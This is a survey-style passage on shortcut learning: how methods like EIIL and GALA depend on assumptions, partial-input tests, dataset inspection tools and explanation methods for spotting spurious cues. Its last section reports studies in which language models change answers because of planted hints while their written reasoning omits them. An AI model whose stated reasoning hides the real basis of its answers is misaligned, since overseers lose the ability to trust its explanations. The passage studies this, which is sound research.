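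These successes depend on the reference model using the shortcut. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying how often the CMNIST label disagreed with the digit's shape, while colour matched the label 85% of the time on average. When more than 20% of the labels disagreed with the shape, colour was the better predictor, the reference model used it, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. When fewer than 10% disagreed, the reference model used shape and EIIL failed, although ordinary training did well. EIIL worked at every rate of disagreement when they replaced the reference model with one programmed to use colour.

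Results from Lin and colleagues on real data show the same dependence. In a task to identify the type of land cover from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa, EIIL raised test accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the reference model had learned the shortcut in this task. In a task to predict house prices, with training on houses built up to 1950 and testing on newer ones, EIIL raised the error from 0.48 to 0.96.

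Each method that uses only labelled data needs an assumption of this kind. Ordinary training gives the intended solution if its inductive bias favours that solution. EIIL and LfF assume that an ordinary or simpler first model relies heavily on the shortcut. HRM, which Lin and colleagues also discuss, sorts the data into clusters and assumes that the shortcut varies more between clusters than the intended cue does. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) assumes that shortcuts are simpler to learn.

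EIIL and LfF also need enough exceptions to learn from. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The cow and camel data has no exceptions, so a background classifier makes no errors that could form a second group.

The methods for graphs divide in a similar way. According to Chen and colleagues, CIGA suits cases where the intended part of the graph predicts the label more strongly than the other part, and DisC suits the reverse. In their tests, CIGA's accuracy was 84.0% when the intended part had a strength of 0.8 and the other part 0.6, but 43.6% when the strengths were 0.7 and 0.9.

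Chen and colleagues then propose a method, GALA, meant to handle both cases without environment labels, and it scored 84.3% and 72.5% in the same two tests. They assume that the two parts do not predict the label equally strongly in any environment, and write that this resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. As worded, the assumption does not resolve it, because both stories satisfy the assumption and produce the same data. The strengths are 75% against 80% and 90% in the first story, and 85% against 80% and 70% in the second. GALA's theorem also assumes that the size of the intended part is known and that the data have already been divided in a way that exposes the shortcut. The tests varied the strengths of the two parts but did not swap their roles, which CMNIST and MCOLOR do.

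A developer can't confirm these assumptions from the labelled data. The two stories produce identical data, so no test on the pooled data can tell them apart, and therefore none can show that the first model learned a shortcut. The assumptions have to come from knowledge of the task. A developer who knows that few photos show cows in the desert has good reason to suspect that the model relies on the background, and to use EIIL. A developer who uses EIIL because it did well on Waterbirds is guessing that the new task is similar.

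Outside information can also enter when developers choose a method's settings. In the experiment on online comments, Creager and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to tune every method, including those that did not use the groups in training. They note that tuning this way gives optimistic results.

Automatic tools can group examples poorly even on datasets where researchers know the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested one such tool, SpRAy, and found that many of its group labels were wrong on some datasets. Correction methods usually worked less well with these labels than with the true ones. SpRAy is also more likely to pick up a cue that is present by chance when the groups differ greatly in size.

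### Could a program at least give a warning?

A program that can't choose between solutions might still warn people that they need to choose. How useful the warning is depends on whether it means that other solutions exist, that the solutions disagree on inputs that will occur, or that their disagreement matters.

The labels almost always fit more than one solution. If differences on unnatural images such as random dots counted, Teney and colleagues write, "virtually all conceivable models would be severely underspecified." A check that flagged every task with more than one solution would flag nearly every task. The flags would be correct, but they would not help a team decide which of its models needs attention.

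Developers need target data to find out whether solutions disagree on inputs that will occur. Suppose a developer has both the animal classifier and the background classifier and runs them on 10,000 photographs from the place of use. The developer can count the disagreements without labels. The classifiers may never disagree on a dairy farm where every cow stands on grass, but they may disagree on thousands of photographs from a region where cattle graze on dry, sandy ground. The photographs have to cover the conditions of use, because those taken only in spring will miss the disagreements that appear when the grass dies in August.

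Unlabelled target data can show where solutions disagree but not which is right. *Active Learning of Robust Models* discusses this problem for programs that choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. The intended cue and the shortcut are equally useful for describing the inputs, so the inputs alone provide no basis for treating them differently.

Whether a disagreement matters depends on what people want the model for. Suppose two classifiers disagree about a photograph of a life-sized plastic cow outside a restaurant. A ministry counting livestock needs "not a cow", while a service that finds pictures for children's books may want "cow". The photograph, the two classifiers and all the training labels could be identical in both cases. The use also affects how serious a mistake is. A wrong label is a nuisance in a holiday album but could be dangerous in a system that stops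 trains for animals on the track.

### Agreement among retrained models

Disagreement among retrained models is good evidence that the labels fit more than one solution, but agreement is only weak evidence that they don't.

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a pipeline always learns the animal and that it always learns the background. Twenty retrained models then give the same answer to every photograph of a cow on sand in a set of unlabelled target data. That result was certain under either possibility, so a count of agreements leaves the probability at 50%. It only counts against the idea that the pipeline sometimes learns one and sometimes the other. (Looking at the answers would settle the matter here, but only because a person can see what the photographs show.)

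Teney and colleagues showed how strong a shared bias can be by training networks on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each of the four predicted the label perfectly, so a model could have used any of them. In each test set, only one still did. Ordinary networks scored 99.8% when it was the digit and about 50% when it was the house number or the vehicle. Networks trained from different starting weights all learned the digit, so a check that relied on their disagreement would have missed the other three cues.

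How much retrained models differ also depends on which parts of training the developer repeats. In Camelyon17, a model must classify tissue images from several hospitals as tumour or normal. In the original benchmark experiments, accuracy at new hospitals varied widely across ten complete networks trained with different seeds. Teney and colleagues kept the internal features of one such network fixed and retrained only the last step, a simple linear classifier. Across six seeds, its accuracy at the new hospitals averaged 68.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. When they instead forced the classifiers to differ from one another, they found some that exceeded 80% at those hospitals using the same features.

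Changing the type of network as well as the seed broadens the check, but the new network may have the same bias. In experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, different types of network shared a bias towards colour.

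## Can people find the problem by inspecting the data?

People who look through the cow and camel photographs know something that isn't in the labels, that cows can stand on sand, so they may notice that none of these cows do. Inspection can thus expose a rival cue before anyone trains a model, including a cue that retraining would miss because every network learns the same shortcut. But someone has to pick out the cue from everything else in the photographs, and the available methods differ mainly in how much of that work they leave to people.

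### Counting combinations of cues

The simplest method is cross-tabulation. Someone records a suspected cue for every example and counts how often each of its values occurs with each label. The 1,000 photographs give this table:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 500 | 0 |
| Camel | 0 | 500 |

Two of the four cells are empty, which is how the complete correlation shows up in the table.

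Filling only one of the empty cells leaves the task underdetermined. Suppose 50 of the cows stood on sand but there were still no camels on grass. The background classifier would get those 50 photographs wrong. But the rule "cow if the animal is cow-shaped or stands on grass" would fit all 1,000 photographs, and it would label a camel on grass a cow.

A table can cover only cues that someone has thought of and recorded. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, note that datasets usually lack these records, and design their method to work without them. For the cow photographs, someone would have to look at all 1,000 and write down "grass" or "sand". If every cow also stood behind a fence and no camel did, the table of backgrounds would not show this.

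Recording more cues soon makes empty cells unavoidable. Twenty yes-or-no cues and two labels give 2²¹ cells, about 2.1 million, so 1,000 photographs would leave over 99.9% of them empty. Most of the missing combinations will never matter, but identifying the ones that do requires knowing where people will use the model.

### Training without the intended cue

A partial-input test can reveal a rival cue that nobody has thought of. Researchers remove the intended cue from every input, train a model on what remains and score it on held-out examples. A model could still score 100% on the cow and camel photographs with a black rectangle over every animal, which would show that something other than the animal predicts the label.

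The best-known examples come from natural language inference. To build two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a sentence (the premise) and wrote three more (the hypotheses): one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Labelling a hypothesis as intended requires seeing its premise. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label.

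The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote false hypotheses by adding a word such as "no" or "nobody", and uncertain ones by adding a cause or purpose. SNLI's instructions gave a sentence about animals outdoors as an example of a true hypothesis, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of true hypotheses in the finished dataset.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same test to ten datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), its classifiers did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers also reveal their labels. Classifiers trained on one such dataset did much better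 on the others than on SNLI, which suggests that the language models' hypotheses share patterns that differ from those in the crowd workers' hypotheses.

A rule that used only the hypothesis would still fall well outside the near-optimal set, since the best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested on complete inputs scored 86.5% on SNLI. The hypothesis is only partly correlated with the label, but a model can still rely on that correlation for the examples where it works.

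Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, ran a similar test on photographs of skin lesions. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered it with a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to hide about 70% of the picture. They trained and tested a network on each version. Even with the largest rectangle, the network distinguished malignant from benign lesions with an AUC above the 67% that 157 German dermatologists achieved on unmasked photographs. With all-black images, the AUC was 50%, the same as guessing.

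The comparison with dermatologists is loose because they judged a separate set of 100 photographs. The masks may also have left some medical information. Bissoto and colleagues used a bigger rectangle when a lesion was too large for the standard one, so the rectangle's size still indicated which lesions were largest, and melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions. A partial-input test can mislead if the masking doesn't completely remove the intended cue.

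### Does a model with the full input use the other cue?

A high partial-input score shows that another cue is enough to predict the labels, but not that a model trained on the full input uses that cue. Even if a model that sees only the background scores 100% on the cow and camel photographs, a model that sees the whole picture could learn either the animal or the background.

Gururangan and colleagues took their result as a sign that models rely on the hypothesis. Their best full-input model scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but 72.7% on the rest. However, the examples that a simple classifier gets wrong may be harder for other reasons.

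Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) test this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that simple or hypothesis-only models had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is false. The new premise has her sitting on the ox in the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis true. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

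On 300 rewritten SNLI examples, a full-input model was right about 73% of the time, so it used the premise. Its accuracy was only 42% when the label changed from "might be true" to "must be true", which suggests that the wording of the hypothesis still had some influence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that full-input models rely on such cues in some cases.

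A low score with the premise hidden doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues showed that models use the number of words the two sentences share, and hiding the premise hides that cue too. Gururangan and colleagues thought to check for it in SNLI, and found that 8.8% of true hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

### Visual questions without the pictures

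Partial-input tests have become a common check on benchmarks for models that accept both images and text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and asked four leading models from 2025 the same questions. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. Part of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, since many of the questions are multiple choice.

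Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. So the text of the questions and answer options is enough for a high score on this benchmark. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models ignore an image when they have one.

A model can do well without the image, either from knowledge of the subject or because the questions follow a pattern peculiar to the dataset. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) looks for such patterns by training a text-only model on part of a benchmark and testing it on the rest. On two benchmarks built from question templates, training raised the model's accuracy by 17.9 and 13.1 points. Training helped little on MMMU, a benchmark of academic questions. But GPT-4o could already answer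 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, probably in large part from general knowledge.

Some benchmarks are hard to pass without the intended input. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks, but only 6.6% without the images and videos. Without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four on every attempt, so most of these passes look like lucky guesses.

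Partial-input tests are less reliable for choosing which examples to delete. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with five answer options. But if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on about 49% of such questions, so many of the deleted questions may need the image.

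Deleting training examples can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes all the false hypotheses containing "no", the word will then appear mostly in the other two classes and predict those instead.

### Searching for words tied to labels

A partial-input test can show that a rival cue exists without identifying it. If the cue is something a program can count, such as a word, a statistical search can name it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test whether each word occurs with a label more often than chance would explain. If a word occurs n times, a share p of those occurrences have the label, and the expected share is p₀, the test statistic is

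z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in its vocabulary at a 1% significance level, corrected for the number of tests. This puts the threshold at a z of about 5, so very few words should pass by luck. A word that occurs 100 times has to appear with one label about 57% of the time to pass, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

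Many words passed, including very common ones such as "for" and "to", which were only slightly associated with the "might be true" label. Gardner and colleagues then gave one-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word had a high z for that label than when it had a low z.

A larger dataset makes these ties easier to detect but does not weaken them. Suppose a word is equally likely to go with either of two labels, but annotators reject a share r of the examples that pair it with the second label. Of the examples with the word that remain, the first label's share is

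0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.2, this is about 56%.

A cue's correlation with the label doesn't show whether the cue is intended. A search through descriptions of the cow and camel photographs would list both "hump" and "sand". Gardner and colleagues avoid having to choose between such cues by defining a competency problem as a task in which no single word should predict the label. They argue that language understanding is a competency problem, so even the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews counts as spurious. A company that only wants to sort ordinary reviews might still be happy to use that correlation.

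Testing one word at a time also misses cues that depend on a combination. Under the exclusive-or rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, neither of the two numbers predicts the label by itself. A program could test every pair of SNLI's 28,000 words, which is about 392 million pairs. Correcting for that many tests raises the threshold only from about 5 to 6.6. The bigger problem is that a pair occurs less often than either of its words, so there is less evidence about each pair.

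Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (*idSCD*, 2026) map similar ties between keywords and classes inside trained models by measuring how closely a model's representation of each keyword matches its representation of each class. They use these maps to identify which datasets a model was trained on. In a controlled test, they could always identify an added dataset from the change in the map, so each dataset seems to leave its own pattern of ties. But the method does not distinguish intended ties from unintended ones, and it needs a trained model.

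### Describing the differences in words

Photographs don't come divided into words. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, present VisDiff, which takes two sets of images and describes how they differ. It works in two stages:

1. An image model writes captions for 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences. VisDiff repeats this with other samples.
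2. Another model scores how well each proposed description fits every image, and VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well their scores separate the two sets.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. In a hard pair, one set might show people doing yoga in the mountains and the other might show people meditating there.

| Kind of difference | Score for the top description | Score for the best of the top five |
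|---|---|---|
| Mostly style, such as sketches | 78% | 96% |
| Easy | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | 61% | 80% |

GPT-4 graded the answers, giving half credit for a partial match, and its grades agreed fairly well with people's (correlation 0.80). Every pair in this benchmark has a real difference, so the scores don't measure false alarms. VisDiff discards proposals that fail a significance test at the 5% level, but about five out of 100 meaningless proposals would pass it by chance.

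The cow and camel photographs would also be harder to interpret, because they differ in both animal and background. The top five descriptions could all be versions of "cows", with "grassy fields" further down the list. The captions also limit what VisDiff can propose, because they often mention a field but rarely the make of the camera.

For text, researchers have used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each document with a few active features out of a large set. People can often recognise a feature as a concept. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) that selects the features that best predict the label. A language model then compares texts in which a feature is strong with texts in which it is absent, and describes the difference.

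*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that listing concepts nobody has thought of is what sparse autoencoders do best. But *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders trained with different seeds often learn different features, so one run may miss a concept that another finds. Searching many features will also turn up some that predict the label by chance, which is a reason to combine the search with formal statistical tests, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) does.

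*Conditional Hypothesis Generation* also lets researchers hold chosen properties constant, so that a feature counts only if it adds to the prediction. Holding the intended cue constant would not reveal the background cue in the cow and camel photographs, because the animal already determines the label and the background cannot improve the prediction.

These tools could also compare the preferred and rejected answers used to train reward models. But some faults don't appear as a difference between the two sets. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, lists were equally common in both sets, so a search for formats tied to the label would have missed them, even though several reward models came to favour lists.

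### Do people draw the right conclusions from a model's errors?

Other tools group similar errors made by a trained model and leave people to work out what the examples in each group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this.

Johnson and colleagues recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 everyday photographs and wrote down what kind of photograph the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each chose a third of the groups, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. To check a description, the researchers found photographs that matched it and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object in general.

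They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the group of photographs seemed to have a clear theme. Of the descriptions based on the two algorithms' groups, 61% were correct overall, and 60% were correct when the description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that algorithms designed to find errors may collect the few failures from a kind of photograph that the model usually gets right.

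Three students described each group. When the algorithms had chosen the group, the three descriptions were equivalent only 25% of the time and all different 30% of the time. The students had no special knowledge of the subject, and experts might do better. But anyone who acts on such a description should first test it on other examples, as Johnson and colleagues did.

Like EIIL, these tools need exceptions, and the cow and camel collection has none. If it included a few cows on sand, they could form a group and make the problem easy to see.

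### Cues that people do not see

People can notice a pattern by looking at a small part of a large dataset, but they may miss rare exceptions. Someone who looks at a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs will see about 50 cows, all on grass. But if just one of the 1,000 photographs showed a cow on sand, the sample would have only a 10% chance of including it.

Looking at more examples doesn't help people find cues they can't perceive. Asadi and colleagues argue that people cannot find by hand all the patterns that let models answer visual questions without images. They found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. They infer that when the model isn't told this, it uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. The result suggests that asking a model to guess underestimates how much the text reveals about the answers. But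 the experiment compared two prompts on one model and didn't measure which patterns people could find.

Atanov and colleagues' labels, which are based on the green value of a single pixel, are a clearer case. A caption would not mention that pixel either. A program that tested each pixel against the label would find it immediately, but would struggle with a cow's shape, which people recognise at a glance but which can't be identified from any single pixel.

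People can use records of how the data was collected to find a cue they may not notice in the data itself. Radiologists may not notice what makes one hospital's X-rays look different from another's, although Zech and colleagues' networks could tell them apart. But if the dataset records where each X-ray came from, a table of diagnoses by hospital will show that pneumonia is much more common at some hospitals than at others.

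## Can asking for explanations reveal which solution was learned?

Inspecting a dataset can reveal many cues that predict the label, but a trained model may rely on only one or two. Explanation methods examine the trained model to try to show which cues it uses. If the explanation of a "cow" prediction highlights the grass, someone who hadn't thought to check the background may notice the problem.

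### How do explanation methods work?

Attribution methods give each part of an input a number for its contribution to the model's answer. For images, these numbers form a heatmap. In a linear model, a part's contribution is its weight times its value. The earlier linear model had weights (t, 1 − t, 0) for shape, grass and sand, so for a cow on grass, shape contributes t and grass contributes 1 − t. Changing t changes these contributions without changing any prediction on the training photographs. An attribution can therefore distinguish solutions that score the same on a held-out test.

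Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use a version for neural networks called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output score and works backwards. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed into it:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j,

where R is a unit's share and z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. For example, a unit with a share of 0.8 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 0.6 and 0.2. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the original score.

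Other attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often all black, to the real one.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's answers. LIME divides a photograph into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the model's answer each time. It then fits a simple linear model to these answers, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original. Suppose a classifier responds like this to a cow on grass:

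| Visible patches | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|
| Animal and grass | 0.98 |
| Grass only | 0.95 |
| Animal only | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.49 |

The formula 0.49 + 0.03·(animal) + 0.46·(grass) fits all four rows, so LIME would highlight the grass. The method works here because greying out patches separates two cues that always occur together in the training data. But the classifier may respond differently to a cow on real sand than to a cow on a grey background.

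A heatmap also shows only where a cue is, not what it is. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of patches could explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Similarly, a heatmap centred on a cow's body doesn't show whether the model uses the animal's shape or its brown colour.

Concept methods test for a cue that a person has named. To test for grass with one such method, TCAV, a developer collects photographs with and without grass and trains a linear classifier to separate them by the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce. The classifier's weights define a "grass" direction. TCAV then measures how the "cow" score changes when the activations move in that direction.

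Training-example methods look for the labelled examples that most affected an answer. Influence functions estimate how the error on a test example would change if a training example had slightly more weight:

influence = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of an example's error with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A strongly negative value means the training example helped. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, computed them on linear models they had trained to imitate the networks.

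Language models can also explain themselves in words, either by writing out their reasoning before answering or by describing their own behaviour when asked.

### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

The main argument for explanations is that they let people use knowledge that isn't in the labels. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

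A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on held-out messages (88.6%) but more accurate on a separate religion dataset (69.0% against 57.3%). A developer who relied on held-out accuracy would therefore choose the wrong classifier. Crowd workers without machine learning expertise usually chose the right one when they saw explanations from both. In another experiment, crowd workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant, and the retrained classifiers did better on the religion dataset, which none of the workers had seen.

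Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations on a classifier they had trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the explanations. Three evaluators judged whether each student had identified the snow or background as something the classifier might be using.

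| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the students had help besides the explanations. Two of the ten photographs were disputed inputs, and nearly half of the students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and it didn't test whether explanations would make students suspicious of a sound classifier too.

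Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut that researchers had not planted. They examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well on the held-out test. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming the picture's source. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed that classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

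Reading heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, which groups them automatically:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Cluster them by similarity.
4. Look for clearly separated clusters and show those to a person.

SpRAy found four clusters for the older classifier's horse photographs. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

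SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they manually checked heatmaps for all 20 classes. Software had padded the images to make them square, and the network recognised some aeroplanes by this padding, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane images. Changing how the software padded the images strongly affected the network's output. SpRAy clustered the heatmaps automatically, but a person still had to recognise that the padding was not part of the aeroplane.

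### Finding a cue without knowing what to look for

Snow and source tags are easy to see once a heatmap highlights them. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on less visible cues as well, and with users who did not know there was a cue to find. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class in each dataset.

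They then checked that the models used the cue. They added the cue to images that a model had put in other classes and counted how often the model's answer changed to the cue's class. Models that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the cue. Clean models had to switch less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four attribution methods for the bone-age task.

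| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the cue, against an ideal map showing only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Model that relies on the cue, against a clean model, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Model that relies on the cue, against a clean model, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps usually revealed the tag when the image contained one, but they largely failed to reveal the blur. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps gave no warning on images without the tag. At the low end of the range, 0.35, the two models' heatmaps differed noticeably. But a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and a user with only one model has no clean model for comparison.

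The last row measures false alarms. When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of clean models looked moderately similar to those of models that used it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient heatmaps of clean models matched the ideal tag-only map slightly better (0.76) than those of models that relied on the tag (0.71). So a heatmap that highlights the tag is not enough to show that the model uses it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had stronger evidence because they also removed the tag and pasted it onto other images.

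When Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, TCAV revealed the tag and stripes but not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not show that anything was wrong. They also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by dividing images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

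Influence functions worked when the test image contained the cue, because the most influential training images tended to contain it too. But someone has to choose such an image and notice what the training images have in common. In the models that used the cue, the most influential images came from the correct class more often, which could make a faulty model look more trustworthy.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned only one of two groups about possible unintended cues. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

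| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and it did so only with a warning. Even without a warning, participants rated the faulty model one point lower with an explanation than without one. With heatmaps or TCAV, they also rated it one point below the clean model. Influential examples lowered the clean model's rating by just as much, so they seem to have made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart.

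### Is the information there but hard to see?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a classifier. They used two datasets of computer-drawn shapes and planted three cues: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds of network using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each, where guessing would score 50%.

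| Dataset and cue | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All three kinds of explanation contained information about whether a network relied on the cue. On 3dshapes, even heatmaps for images without the cue, from classes it had never accompanied, contained this information. The classifier was right about at least 98% of these heatmaps, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in them that would alert a person.

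These results are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues, because the information in an explanation is useful only to a reader who knows how to interpret it. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 networks, labeled by whether each network relied on the cue. The people in Adebayo's study had no such training. A developer usually can't train a classifier like this, because anyone who can produce 70 networks that rely on a cue already knows the cue. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue, so their results don't show that one trained on squares and stripes could detect reliance on grass.

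They also criticise the similarity measure. In their toy test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, almost as high as perfect heatmaps. But Adebayo and colleagues estimated that two random images would score below 0.001, so the measure seems to depend heavily on how researchers apply it. This makes the heatmap scores less reliable but doesn't affect the study with 200 people.

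### Does a language model's reasoning mention the cue?

Researchers test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* describes a typical version. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without the hint, then gets the same question with a statement that a Stanford professor thinks a different, randomly chosen answer is right. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

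*Thought Branches* (2025) notes that hints change models' answers even when the reasoning never mentions them. It considers the possibility that a hint adds a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. In that case, no single sentence would look wrong to a reader. To investigate, the paper regenerates the reasoning from different points and measures how the final answers change.

The results vary by model and task. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier study found that three models trained to reason at length were considerably more faithful than ordinary ones. But that study used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, an appeal to the user's opinion. Other work reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out key factors.

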